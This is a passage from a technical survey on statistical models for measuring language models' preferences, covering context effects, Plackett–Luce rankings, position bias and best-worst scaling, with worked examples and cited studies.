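Adding an option can also make an existing one more popular. Suppose a model is choosing between the infographic (B) and the kayak (D), and the researcher adds "You receive a kayak with a cracked hull". This outcome is clearly worse than D but not clearly worse than B. If the model now chooses D more often relative to B, the cracked kayak has acted as a decoy, which psychologists call the attraction effect. Similarly, adding a very expensive, very good printer to a choice between a cheap one and a mid-priced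 one can make the mid-priced printer more popular because it is now in the middle. This is called the compromise effect.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) looked for both effects in 501 people and their "digital twins". A twin is a language model that is given one person's answers to over 500 questions and told to answer as that person. Each person and each twin made three hypothetical purchases: a printer, a television and a telephone plan. One purchase offered two options, one added a decoy and one added an extreme option. In the table, a positive coefficient means that the added option raised the log-odds of choosing the target.

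| Effect | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 0.18 (p = 0.01) | −0.24 (p = 0.10) |
| Compromise | 0.06 (p = 0.38) | −0.54 (p < 0.001) |

Only the people showed the attraction effect. The twins showed a reversed compromise effect, while the people showed no compromise effect overall. The twins also chose the target far more often than the people did in every condition, which left less room for a decoy to raise the target's share.

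Older models did respond to decoys when choosing on an employer's behalf. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates. Adding a candidate who was inferior to only one of the original two made the models more likely to choose that one. The two studies differ in models, options and role, so comparing them cannot show which difference explains the results. Buchanan and Foster's study does not settle this either, because their third portfolio was worse than both of the others and so favoured neither.

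### Models that allow for the list

The nested logit handles near-duplicates by placing similar outcomes in a group, or nest, whose members share some of their noise. With A and its copy in one nest, the probability of B becomes

P(B) = e^V_B / (e^V_B + 2^λ · e^V_A)

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the noise is independent and B has its logit probability of 0.155. As λ approaches 0, the two wordings share all their noise and B returns to 0.269. A value of 0.5 gives 0.206. The correlated probit does the same job with normal noise, and lets the researcher estimate a separate correlation for each pair of outcomes. It is more flexible than the nested logit, but its probabilities have no simple formula and usually require simulation.

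Neither model can produce a strong attraction effect. If utilities and noise do not depend on the list, adding an outcome can take wins from D but cannot give it new ones, so D's probability cannot rise. The nested logit also cannot reproduce Laya's errors, because it never gives B a probability below 0.155.

In context-effect models, an outcome's utility depends on which other outcomes are listed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, write this utility as a base value plus adjustments for each other outcome present, for each pair of others, and so on. A decoy raises the utility of the better version of itself, and a near-duplicate lowers the utility of the outcome it resembles. A compromise effect is a positive adjustment to the middle outcome that appears only when both extremes are present.

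With every adjustment included, such a model can fit any set of choice probabilities, so a good fit is not evidence that the model is right. With four outcomes, each one already needs eight terms. Keeping only the adjustments for single rivals still leaves 249,500 of them for the 500 outcomes of Mazeika and colleagues. An outcome also no longer has one utility that a researcher can report.

A mixture of orderings, which Chawla and colleagues fitted to pairwise choices, can also break the condition. Suppose 73.1 per cent of a model's answers come from an ordering with both wordings of A far above B, and the rest from one with B far above both. B is then still chosen 26.9 per cent of the time when the second wording of A is added to the list. This mixture and a single noisy ordering give identical results on the pair A and B alone, but a well-chosen list of options can distinguish them.

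### Position and labels

Buchanan and Foster measured position bias by offering each model two identical portfolios. Their index for this test is 1 if the model splits its choices evenly and 0 if it always gives the same letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest of the 12 original models at 0.836, a split of about 58 to 42. Seven models scored below 0.02. All the open-weight models except Gemma 4 31B leaned towards the first option. Replacing the letters with random labels made no meaningful difference, which suggests the bias comes more from position than from the letter A.

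Two orders are enough to balance a pair, but four outcomes have 24 possible orders. Rotating the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) puts each outcome in each position once. However, B still comes directly after A in three of the four lists, so random orders are better if neighbouring outcomes may affect each other. Assigning answer labels independently of position makes it possible to distinguish a bias toward a label from a bias toward a position.

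As with pairs, averaging over positions distorts the spacing of the utilities. Adding a separate term for each position corrects this only if the position bias is the same for every outcome. Jev's bias varied by outcome. A paraphrase of the wrong label shifted the log-odds by 0.57 when it came first and 0.36 when it came last, while an unrelated label had little average effect in either position.

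## Ranking a whole list of outcomes

A ranking question asks a language model to put outcomes in order, whereas a multi-option choice asks only for its top outcome. A full ranking includes every outcome on the list, and a partial ranking includes only some. For example, the model may name only its top two out of four (a top-k ranking, with k = 2), or it may order ten outcomes from a collection of 500 without seeing the rest.

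### Repeated choice of the best remaining outcome

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of multi-option choices. The respondent picks its favourite from the whole list, crosses it off, picks its favourite from what remains, and goes on until one outcome is left. If every pick follows the multinomial logit with the same utilities, and the picks are independent, the probability of a ranking is the product of the probabilities of the picks. Number the outcomes by their place in the ranking, from 1 to n. Then

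P(ranking) = Π e^V_i / (e^V_i + e^V_(i+1) + … + e^V_n)

where the product runs over i from 1 to n − 1. With the utilities of the running example (2, 1, 0 and −1), the order A, B, C, D takes three picks:

| Still on the list | Pick | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A | 7.389 / 11.475 = 0.644 |
| B, C, D | B | 2.718 / 4.086 = 0.665 |
| C, D | C | 1.000 / 1.368 = 0.731 |

The product is 0.313, so even this order, the most likely of the 24 possible, would appear in fewer than one list in three.

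If the noise is Gumbel, drawing noise once for each outcome and sorting the outcomes by U gives the same ranking probabilities as choosing repeatedly with fresh draws. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Yellott. Let T = e^−U. With Gumbel noise, T exceeds a number t with probability exp(−t · e^V), so T behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at a constant rate of e^V. The outcome with the highest U has the shortest wait, so A ranks first with its multinomial logit probability. These waits are memoryless, so if A's wait ends first, the remaining waits for B, C and D have the same distributions as at the start. Normal noise lacks this property, so sorting one set of draws and choosing repeatedly with fresh draws are different models, as *Choosing to Rank* (Ragain and Ugander, 2018) points out.

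If a researcher deletes some outcomes from a Plackett–Luce ranking, the order of the rest still follows the model with the same utilities, as *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes. A therefore places above B in 73.1 per cent of rankings of all four outcomes, the same rate at which it wins direct choices between the two. This consistency between full and partial rankings lets a researcher have a language model rank overlapping blocks of a long list and fit one set of utilities to all the blocks. It depends on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which language models often violate.

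Plackett–Luce also assumes that the noise has a particular shape. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) shows that it has the same form as a standard model of survival times in medical statistics. Both assume that the ratio between two rates never changes. An outcome that a language model sometimes ranks near the top and sometimes near the bottom is likely to break this assumption, so its fitted utility may be misleading.

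### The rank-ordered logit

Because the formula is a product of choice probabilities, any program for the multinomial logit can fit it. The researcher turns the ranking A, B, C, D into three records: A chosen from four, B from the remaining three and C from the remaining two. This procedure is called the rank-ordered or exploded logit. For a top-k ranking, the records stop after k choices, so the probability of "A, then B" is 0.644 × 0.665 = 0.428. The same fit can include lists of different lengths, and *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) describes a package that also accepts ties.

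The procedure assumes that the utilities and the scale parameter are the same at every step. A respondent that ranks its favourites carefully and the rest almost at random would violate this assumption. A researcher can check for this by estimating a separate scale parameter for each step. Ragain and Ugander found a related weakness in data that included sushi preferences, election ballots, car races and search results. Context-effect models predicted first place about as well as Plackett–Luce but predicted later places much better.

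### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Researchers who already have a program for the Bradley–Terry model may prefer to split each ranking into pairs, which is called rank breaking. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives the example of a four-item ranking, which yields six pairs. If the Plackett–Luce model is correct, one item in a pair ranks above the other as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so the utilities will still be accurate given enough rankings.

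The pairs in a ranking depend on each other, however. Once A is above B and B is above C, A must be above C, so the third pair adds no evidence. Multiplying the six Bradley–Terry probabilities for the ranking A, B, C, D gives 0.289 instead of 0.313. The missing probability belongs to combinations of answers that contain cycles, which no ranking can contain. Six pairs allow 64 combinations, and only 24 of them form a ranking. If all four utilities are equal, the pairwise formula gives those 24 rankings a total probability of 24/64, or 0.375. Ragain and Ugander show that this total changes with the utilities, so the product of pairs is not a proper probability model for rankings.

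One ranking of 15 outcomes yields 105 pairs. If the outcomes are about equally attractive, an analyst who counts these pairs as 105 independent answers will report standard errors less than half as large as they should be. Resampling whole rankings instead of individual pairs avoids this error. In the simulations in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), pairs inferred from ranked lists gave worse results overall than the same number of direct comparisons, as one would expect if the inferred pairs are partly redundant.

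Splitting a ranking into pairs also discards the record of which outcomes were still available at each step. If the rest of the list affects a language model's choices, ranking A above B in a list of 15 is a different observation from choosing A over B in a direct question.

### Best first or worst first

A respondent could also build a ranking from the bottom, by removing the worst outcome, then the worst of those left, and so on. *Learning Rank Functionals* (2014) calls this the reverse Plackett–Luce model. At each step, the probability of removing an outcome is proportional to e^−V.

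The two models agree for pairs but not for longer lists. Suppose one outcome has a utility of 2 and three others have a utility of 0. Ranking from the best down, the first outcome comes top with probability

e² / (e² + 3) = 7.389 / 10.389 = 0.711.

Ranking from the worst up, it comes top only if it survives three rounds of removal. Since e^−2 is 0.135, the probability is

3/3.135 × 2/2.135 × 1/1.135 = 0.789.

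The difference comes from the skewed noise. When ranking from the best down, the noise has a long upper tail, so each of the three weaker outcomes has a chance of an unusually high draw. When ranking from the worst up, the noise has a long lower tail, so a weaker outcome is less likely to come first and a stronger one is more likely to come last. Ragain and Ugander cite a result of Luce's that, for three or more outcomes, the two models coincide only when every order is equally likely.

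Assuming the wrong direction distorts the utilities. If the first outcome comes top in 78.9 per cent of lists and an analyst wrongly assumes that the respondent ranked from the best down, the analyst would estimate its utility as 2.42 above the others instead of 2. The best-fitting direction may not be the obvious one. Ragain and Ugander found that worst-first models fitted people's sushi rankings slightly better than best-first models.

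Some models are the same whichever direction the ranking is made in. One ranks outcomes by sorting normally distributed draws, and direction doesn't matter because the normal distribution is symmetrical. Another is the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes exponentially less likely with each pair that it orders differently from a central ranking. The Mallows model estimates an ordering but not utilities.

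*Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) tested whether language models give the same order when they rank from best to worst and from worst to best. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, ranked the four answers to each of 1,140 multiple-choice exam questions both ways. GPT-4o ranked the same answer best in 85.4 per cent of cases but gave the same full order in only 44.6 per cent. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 61.4 and 28.3 per cent. The temperature was 0, so random sampling explains little of the difference between the two orders.

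They also removed one answer and had the models rank the other three. On a scale where 100 means an unchanged order, the similarity to the original ranking was 50 to 66 after removing the correct answer and 65 to 81 after removing a wrong one. Exam questions probably exaggerate the problem, since they provide a clear basis for putting the correct answer first but little basis for ordering the wrong ones. Removing an answer also moves others up the list, so the scores mix the effects of removal and position. Still, the format affected even first place. Four of the models were about 5 to 6 percentage points less accurate in their top-ranked answer than when asked for a single answer, while GPT-4o was 5.6 points more accurate.

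### How a language model writes a ranking

A language model writes a list from beginning to end, and each item depends on the prompt and on what the model has already written. The probability of the whole list is therefore a product of one probability per item, whether or not Plackett–Luce holds. Plackett–Luce adds the assumption that each probability depends only on the utilities of the outcomes still available. For example, C should be as likely to come third after "A, B" as after "B, A".

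A language model may well break this condition, because the text it has just written is part of its input. For example, putting two outcomes about nature at the top of a list could make the model more likely to put a third one next. The model also cannot remove an odd early pick from the list. If the model reasons before it answers, it can settle the order in its reasoning and then copy it out, in which case the written sequence is little evidence of how it made the choices.

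Models can also leave items out, repeat them or invent new ones. When models ranked four exam answers, Zhao and colleagues saw repetition in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Older models failed much more often on longer lists. In *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025) had three models rank 40 objects that might be in a car, such as an umbrella, by their relevance to each of 23 trips. GPT-4 Turbo returned a usable ranking for 7 trips, Gemini Pro for 2 and Llama 2 for none. More recent models can handle far longer lists. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected 240 complete rankings of 140 moral statements from 12 models, using a program to check that each list contained every statement exactly once.

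A single ranking, even a flawless one, doesn't measure noise. It gives the order of the outcomes but not the spacing between their utilities, because it puts no upper limit on the gaps. The same is true of a pair in which the same outcome always wins.

Repeating the question helps only if the answers vary. Zheng and colleagues ran each model ten times at a temperature of 0 and ten times at 0.7. Some models, including Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, gave nearly the same ranking every time. But changing the wording altered the rankings noticeably.

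### The order of the input list

The order in which the prompt lists the outcomes can affect how the model ranks them. To measure this effect, researchers shuffle the list several times and compare the resulting rankings, often with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For example, the rankings A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D put five of the six pairs in the same order, so their tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67.

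In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) gave three small open-weight models a user's history and a list of 25 films or books to rank for that user, presenting each list in 20 random orders. They sorted the items by the probability the model gave each item's label, rather than having it write out a ranking, so only the input order varied. The average tau was between 0.58 and 0.70, which means that two rankings of the same list agreed on the order of 79 to 85 per cent of pairs on average. Even the single ordering that best fitted all 20 rankings contradicted 10 to 14 per cent of their pairwise orders.

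The direction of the bias depends on the model. Llama 3.2 3B was more likely to put films in its top five when they were near the end of the list. In a test in *Reasoning to Rank* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite bias and ranked the same musical product higher when it was listed first than when it was listed 10th or 20th. *ResRank* (2026) attributes such effects to the way these models process each item, with access to the items before it but not to those after it. Reversing a list that a search engine had sorted by relevance lowered the quality of ResRank's rankings by more than six points.

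The usual remedy is to combine rankings from several input orders, according to *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026). When Bito and colleagues combined three shuffled lists into each ranking, tau rose to between 0.72 and 0.80. It rose to between 0.76 and 0.83 when they took only the top item from each answer, removed it, reshuffled the rest and asked again. This procedure follows the Plackett–Luce model's process of repeated choice, and the items already chosen can't influence the next pick because they are no longer in the prompt.

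Checking for an even average across positions is not enough, because a bias can cancel out across items and still change the order of each list. One correction method, adapted from a system called STELLA, made films' chances of reaching the top five in Llama's rankings more equal across input positions, but rankings from different shuffles barely agreed, with a tau of 0.12.

If the temperature is 0 and only the input order varies, the noise in the rankings comes from the model's sensitivity to that order, and the fitted scale parameter reflects this sensitivity. Wide gaps between utilities then indicate that the rankings change little when the list is shuffled, not necessarily that the model has strong preferences.

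### Direct rankings and pairwise rankings of the same items

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 obtained rankings of the same items both directly and from pairs. Sato (2025), in *Interestingness First Classifiers*, had GPT-5 nano judge which facts would make the most interesting basis for a prediction, such as using humidity to guess whether a room is occupied. The pairwise ranking ordered the facts by how many comparisons each one won. Sato produced 20 rankings with each method and calculated the average tau between rankings from the same method:

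| Items | Direct ranking | Ranking from pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 facts about a room | 0.615 | 0.854 |
| 7 facts about scientific papers | 0.689 | 0.766 |

The pairwise rankings were more stable than the direct rankings, even though the lists were very short. But each pairwise ranking pools many answers, while each direct ranking is a single answer. Pooling several direct rankings would probably narrow the gap, as it did for Bito and colleagues. The comparison also covers only how consistent each method's results are, and two stable methods can still produce different orders.

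Ajayi and colleagues' checks of their seven-step ladders provide evidence on whether pairwise choice and ranking agree. GPT-5.5 compared all 21 pairs of variants in both orders and separately ranked the seven in one shuffled list. A ladder passed only if the ranking matched the intended order exactly and at least 95 per cent of the pairwise answers did too, which allows two errors in 42. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed both tests and a third one on the quality of the steps. In those 100, the two formats could have put at most one pair in opposite orders. More than 100 ladders may have shown this level of agreement, since some of the other 46 may have failed only the third test.

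These cases were easy, however, because the variants differed in one property, such as the size of a benefit, and the ranking prompt named the property and stated whether more of it was better. The result shows that GPT-5.5 can sort seven items consistently when the order is clear. It provides little evidence about whether the model can do the same with outcomes as different as a new species and a kayak.

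Karnysheva and colleagues compared the formats on harder material, by checking rankings of 40 objects against the preferences of a model user. GPT-4 Turbo's complete lists matched 94 per cent of the user's strict preferences, compared with 85 per cent for its rankings built from pairs. For Gemini Pro, the figures were 83 and 84 per cent. The list scores cover only the trips with usable lists, 7 for GPT-4 Turbo and 2 for Gemini Pro, which may have been easier, whereas the pairwise scores cover all 23 trips. The measure also favours lists because it does not penalise putting tied objects in order. The user sorted the 40 objects into fewer than four groups of equally relevant objects on average, but a strict ranking puts every object in order, so a single list cannot show which of its steps reflect a preference and which are arbitrary.

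A pairwise ranking also depends on how the answers are combined. *AuthorityBench* (2026), which tests how well language models judge the authority of sources, compared three methods. One sorted the items by swapping neighbours according to individual pairwise verdicts, so a single inconsistent answer could misplace an item. Another had the model score both items in each pair, then averaged each item's scores over all its comparisons, and it consistently gave better rankings. A direct ranking and a pairwise one can therefore disagree because of the sorting method rather than the model's answers.

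## Best-worst scaling

In a best-worst question, the respondent picks only the best and the worst from a small set of outcomes, often four. The respondent doesn't have to order the others, which is useful because language models often order the middle outcomes inconsistently, as GPT-4o did with exam answers.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) credits the method to Jordan Louviere, who introduced it in 1991 and drew on work from the 1960s by the mathematical psychologists Anthony Marley and Duncan Luce. According to *Best-Worst Scaling*, by Louviere, Flynn and Marley, Louviere began using the task before he could explain how it worked. He thought it would add information about the less attractive options, and spent several years working out how to interpret the data. *Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices* (Marley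 and Louviere, 2005) sets out three overlapping classes of models for the answers. Market researchers usually call the format MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. Some personality tests use it under the name MOLE (most and least), according to *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025).

### Five pairs from two picks

Suppose a language model picks the new species (A) as the best of the four outcomes in the running example and the kayak (D) as the worst. The first pick ranks A above B, C and D, and the second ranks A, B and C above D. Both picks cover the pair A and D, so together they determine the order of five of the six pairs. The remaining pair is the infographic (B) and the world record (C).

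Picking the best and worst of n outcomes determines the order of 2n − 3 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With three outcomes, this covers all three pairs and gives a full ranking. With five outcomes it covers 7 of 10 pairs, and with eight only 13 of 28. As with pairs taken from a ranking, an analyst should not count the five pairs obtained from a set of four outcomes as independent observations.

### Balanced designs and a simple score

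A researcher with more than a handful of outcomes has to divide them into overlapping sets. In a balanced design, every outcome appears equally often, and so does every pair of outcomes. For example, 13 outcomes can be arranged in 13 sets of four, with each outcome in four sets and each pair together in one.

Perfect balance quickly becomes impractical as the number of items grows. Covering every pair among the 500 outcomes of Mazeika and colleagues just once would take at least 20,792 sets of four. Kiritchenko and Mohammad instead drew sets at random, with twice as many sets as items and each item in eight different sets. For 500 outcomes, this means 1,000 sets, and each outcome appears with at most 24 of the other 499. The fit can still compare two outcomes that never appear together, for example when each appears in a set with the same third outcome.

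The usual score needs no fitting program:

score = (times best − times worst) / appearances

If the new species appears in eight sets and a model picks it as best five times and never as worst, its score is (5 − 0)/8 = 0.625. A kayak that also appears in eight sets, with one best pick and four worst picks, scores (1 − 4)/8 = −0.375. Scores run from −1 to 1. An outcome scores 0 when the model picks it as best and as worst equally often, so a score of 0 doesn't necessarily mean the outcome is neutral.

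Haider, Perschl and Rehbein (2025) point out in *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* that with eight appearances, the score moves in steps of 1/8 and can take only 17 values. A list of 500 outcomes will therefore contain many ties. The score also ignores the strength of an outcome's rivals, so an outcome that happens to meet strong ones scores lower. A fitted model corrects for this. Kiritchenko and Mohammad cite earlier evidence that in practice the simple score gives similar results to a multinomial logit.

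### Two models for one answer

The MaxDiff model treats the answer as a choice of the pair with the largest difference. With four outcomes, there are 12 possible answers, because any of the four can be best and any of the other three worst. The respondent perceives the difference in utility for each one, plus noise, and reports the largest. If the noise is independent Gumbel noise, the probability follows the multinomial logit over these 12 answers:

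P(b best, w worst) = e^(V_b − V_w) / Σ e^(V_i − V_j)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different outcomes. A and D are three logits apart, so the numerator for "A best, D worst" is e³, or 20.086. The 12 terms of the sum add up to 44.443, which gives a probability of 0.452. Marley and Pihlens (2012), in *Models of best–worst choice and ranking among multiattribute options (profiles)*, attribute this model to Marley and Louviere.

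In the sequential model, the respondent picks the best outcome first and then the worst of the rest. The first pick is an ordinary multi-option choice, and the respondent picks A with probability 0.644. For the second pick, the probability of choosing an outcome as worst is proportional to e^−V, which is 0.368 for B, 1 for C and 2.718 for D. The respondent therefore picks D with probability 2.718/4.086, or 0.665. The probability of picking A as best and D as worst is the product of the two, 0.428.

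A respondent might also start with the worst. This makes no difference to "A best, D worst" here, because the four utilities are evenly spaced, but it changes other answers:

| Answer | MaxDiff | Best, then worst | Worst, then best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A best, D worst | 0.452 | 0.428 | 0.428 |
| A best, C worst | 0.166 | 0.158 | 0.167 |
| B best, D worst | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.158 |

The models' probabilities, 0.452 and 0.428, are so close that a researcher would need nearly 1,800 answers to this one set before the gap reached two standard errors. *Best, worst, and Best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* focuses on another possibility, that the respondent already has a ranking of all the options and reports the top and bottom. If that ranking follows the Plackett–Luce model, the probability of "A best, D worst" is again 0.452, although the match with MaxDiff to three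 decimal places is a coincidence.

The MaxDiff formula also describes a procedure that is easy to run with a language model. The researcher asks for the best outcome in one prompt and the worst in another, and repeats both prompts whenever the two answers are the same. If each pick follows the logit, the probability of picking b as best and w as worst is proportional to e^V_b × e^−V_w = e^(V_b − V_w), and discarding the matching answers leaves exactly the MaxDiff probabilities. In the example, the answers would match 8.3 per cent of the time. When a single prompt asks for both picks, the language model's first answer is in its context as it writes the second, so matches should be rarer and the sequential model is the more natural description.

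The MaxDiff model also shows how the simple score distorts spacing. If a researcher asks about A, B, C and D many times, the expected scores are:

| Outcome | Utility | Share of best picks | Share of worst picks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.679 | 0.012 | 0.667 |
| B | 1 | 0.236 | 0.072 | 0.163 |
| C | 0 | 0.072 | 0.236 | −0.163 |
| D | −1 | 0.012 | 0.679 | −0.667 |

The order is correct, but the gap between B and C is only about two thirds of the gap between A and B, although all three gaps in utility are equal. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different score, the number of best picks divided by the number of worst picks. This ratio has no upper limit and is undefined for an item that is never picked as worst.

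### One scale parameter or two

Both models assume that the best and worst picks are equally noisy. A researcher can relax this assumption by multiplying the utilities by one scale parameter for best picks and another for worst picks. The data determine only the ratio between the two, so researchers usually fix the first at 1 and estimate the second. In the sequential model, lowering the second from 1 to 0.5 reduces D's chance of being picked as the worst of B, C and D from 0.665 to 0.506, and the probability of "A best, D worst" from 0.428 to 0.326. When worst picks are noisier, fitting one scale to both kinds of pick makes the best picks look noisier than they are and the worst picks less noisy.

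Haider and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether language models need two parameters. They measured agreement separately for best and worst picks with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The items were short texts about how common an animal was, so "best" meant the text describing the highest frequency.

| Who agreed with whom | Best picks | Worst picks |
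|---|---|---|
| People with people | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with people | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with people | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

These figures suggest that the worst text was easier to identify, probably because of the material. But the differences are small, each person judged only 50 sets, and the two models agreed with each other slightly more on the best text. The figures therefore don't show whether worst picks are generally more or less noisy than best picks. Since estimating a second parameter takes almost no extra effort, a researcher may as well include it and see whether it differs from 1.

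A second scale parameter helps only if the best and worst picks reflect the same utilities. To check this, a researcher can fit utilities separately to the best picks and the worst picks, then plot the two sets against each other. If only the noise differs, the points lie close to a straight line whose slope gives the ratio of the scales. If some outcomes change rank by more than sampling error can explain, the best and worst questions measure different things.

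### Human judges of words

The strongest evidence for best-worst scaling comes from human respondents. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were. Twenty workers rated each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, ten workers saw each of 6,414 sets of four terms and picked the most positive and the most negative. Each method collected about 64,000 answers, but a best-worst answer requires reading four terms instead of one.

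They measured reliability by randomly splitting the answers in half, scoring the terms from each half and correlating the two rankings. Averaged over 100 splits, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30 per cent as many answers. For a given total number of answers, it made little difference whether they came from more sets or from more workers per set.

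The gap was much wider for difficult phrases. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and only 0.17 with ratings. When a worker rated the same term twice, the two ratings differed in 37 per cent of cases.

The two methods ordered the full set of terms similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93, but the correlation was close to zero for the positive phrases with a negation. Much of that disagreement could be noise, because an ordering that barely correlates with a repeat of itself can't correlate highly with another ordering.

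### Language models as judges of text

Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024), in *You are an expert annotator*, repeated the comparison with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The model judged how intensely the writers of tweets felt joy, anger, fear or sadness. Each figure is the correlation with scores from human judges, averaged over the four emotions:

| Question to GPT-3.5 | One tweet per prompt | Four tweets per prompt |
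|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 1, numbers only | 0.149 | 0.636 |
| Rating from 0 to 10, with descriptions | 0.624 | 0.663 |
| Best-worst scaling | – | 0.781 |

Pairwise comparisons scored 0.768, but only on a subset of 200 tweets per emotion.

Part of the advantage of best-worst scaling comes from showing several texts at once. With the vague scale from 0 to 1, rating four tweets in one prompt closed most of the gap to best-worst scaling, presumably because the other tweets gave the numbers meaning. With the described scale, it closed only about a quarter of the gap. A study that compares single ratings with best-worst answers therefore changes both the kind of answer and the number of items shown together.

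The human scores had come from best-worst scaling, and GPT-3.5 saw the same sets as the human judges. To test whether this favoured the format, Bagdon and colleagues used 1,250 news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100. Best-worst scaling did only slightly better than ratings, with a correlation of 0.684 against 0.675. When each prompt covered all six emotions, as the original human task had, ratings did better, with 0.729 against 0.685. The format that best reproduced the human scores thus depended partly on the format that had produced them. Bagdon and colleagues attribute this to how the scores were distributed, since people's ratings clustered near the low end of the scale, while best-worst scores tend towards a bell curve. Language model preferences have no outside standard to compare against, so we can't tell from these correlations which format measures them more accurately.

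Increasing the number of sets per tweet from two to twelve raised the correlation only from 0.781 to 0.789. Bagdon and colleagues added new sets instead of repeating old ones because, they argued, running a model three times does not replace three people with different perspectives. Some errors persisted with more sets. For example, GPT-3.5 gave an anger score of 0.06 to a tweet that recommended indifference over revenge, while people gave it 0.63. Using twelve sets instead of two reduced this error only from 0.56 to 0.47.

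Two studies from 2025 extended the method to other texts. One, by Haider and colleagues, used reports that Bavarian foresters wrote in 1845 about local wildlife. Three language models each judged 2,000 sets drawn from 1,000 reports. For the best and worst picks taken together, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 agreed with people (kappas of 0.41 and 0.43) about as well as people agreed with each other (0.43). The much smaller Ministral-8B reached 0.32.

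*CHEER-Ekman* (Duong, Luong and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to classify 1,350 sentences by the emotion that a body part expressed, as in "my eyes almost fell out of my head". The model judged sets of four sentences for each of six emotions, and each sentence received the emotion on which it scored highest. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 100, rose from 40.2 with two sets per sentence to 50.6 with 36, then fell to 49.5 with 72. Asking the model directly for the emotion gave 31.6.

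This limit applies to the number of sets, not the number of items in each. Duong and colleagues always showed four sentences per set, but they suspect that a small model may perform poorly on larger sets. A fall of about one point looks more like a plateau than a real decline.

In all these tasks, a language model judges a property of a text, such as anger or abundance, rather than reporting which outcome it would prefer.

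### Language models as stand-ins for consumers

Market researchers come closer to measuring preferences, but they ask the model to imitate somebody else. For *The Viability of Large Language Models for Conjoint and MaxDiff Analysis* (2024), the polling company Ipsos collected more than 250,000 answers from language models that were given descriptions of real survey respondents. In a MaxDiff study of 20 items, the four that people valued most were all in GPT-4's top five. Other models sometimes named the same item as both best and worst. That may well be a failure to follow instructions, since Ipsos asked for all the answers in one prompt and the model could see its first pick.

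Liang and colleagues, several of them at the consumer goods company P&G, used simulated consumers to test advertising claims. When they asked a model to rank all the claims at once, the result did not match real consumers' preferences to a statistically significant degree, but the results from picking the best and worst claims in sets of five did. They also trained some of the models on about 100,000 best-worst examples and put examples in the prompts of the others, so the format alone may not explain the improvement.

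As of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked a language model best-worst questions about outcomes. Pairwise choice remains the norm. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), for instance, collected more than 1.2 million pairwise decisions from five models. The nearest equivalent to best-worst scaling is the study by Zheng and colleagues, but it had each model rank all 140 moral statements and then grouped the ranking into nine columns scored from +4 to −4, with eight statements at each end.

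### Position, wording and refusals

Position bias can affect the best and worst picks differently. In Ipsos's MaxDiff exercises, GPT-4 picked the first option as the worst more often than it picked any other option as the worst. Suppose being listed first adds 1 to the logit for picking an outcome as the worst. If a model has already picked A as the best and the infographic (B) is listed first, the chance that it picks B as the worst rises from 0.090 to 0.212.

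*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) corrects for position in pairwise choices by adding one term to the Bradley–Terry fit. A set of four options needs three such terms for best picks and three more for worst picks, with one position as the baseline for each. Asking for the worst first in half the prompts would show whether the order of the two questions also matters.

A model trained to avoid harm might read "worst" as "most harmful" instead of "least preferred". For example, a model that would rather accept a minor injury to a stranger than do a tedious task might still pick the injury as worst, because it answers the "best" question as a preference and the "worst" question as a moral judgement. The worst picks would then follow a different ordering from the best picks, and no scale parameter can correct for that. "Most preferred" and "least preferred" are safer labels, and Ipsos used them.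 A researcher could measure the effect by running the same sets with both wordings.

Language models may also refuse to name a worst outcome, especially when the set includes deaths or other serious harms. *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (2024) reports that developers had set most chat models of the time to decline questions about personal opinions. Researchers still prepare for refusals. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) includes a prompt telling simulated survey respondents that a valid answer always exists and that refusing would keep the simulation from finishing. Such pressure produces more answers, but some may be arbitrary.

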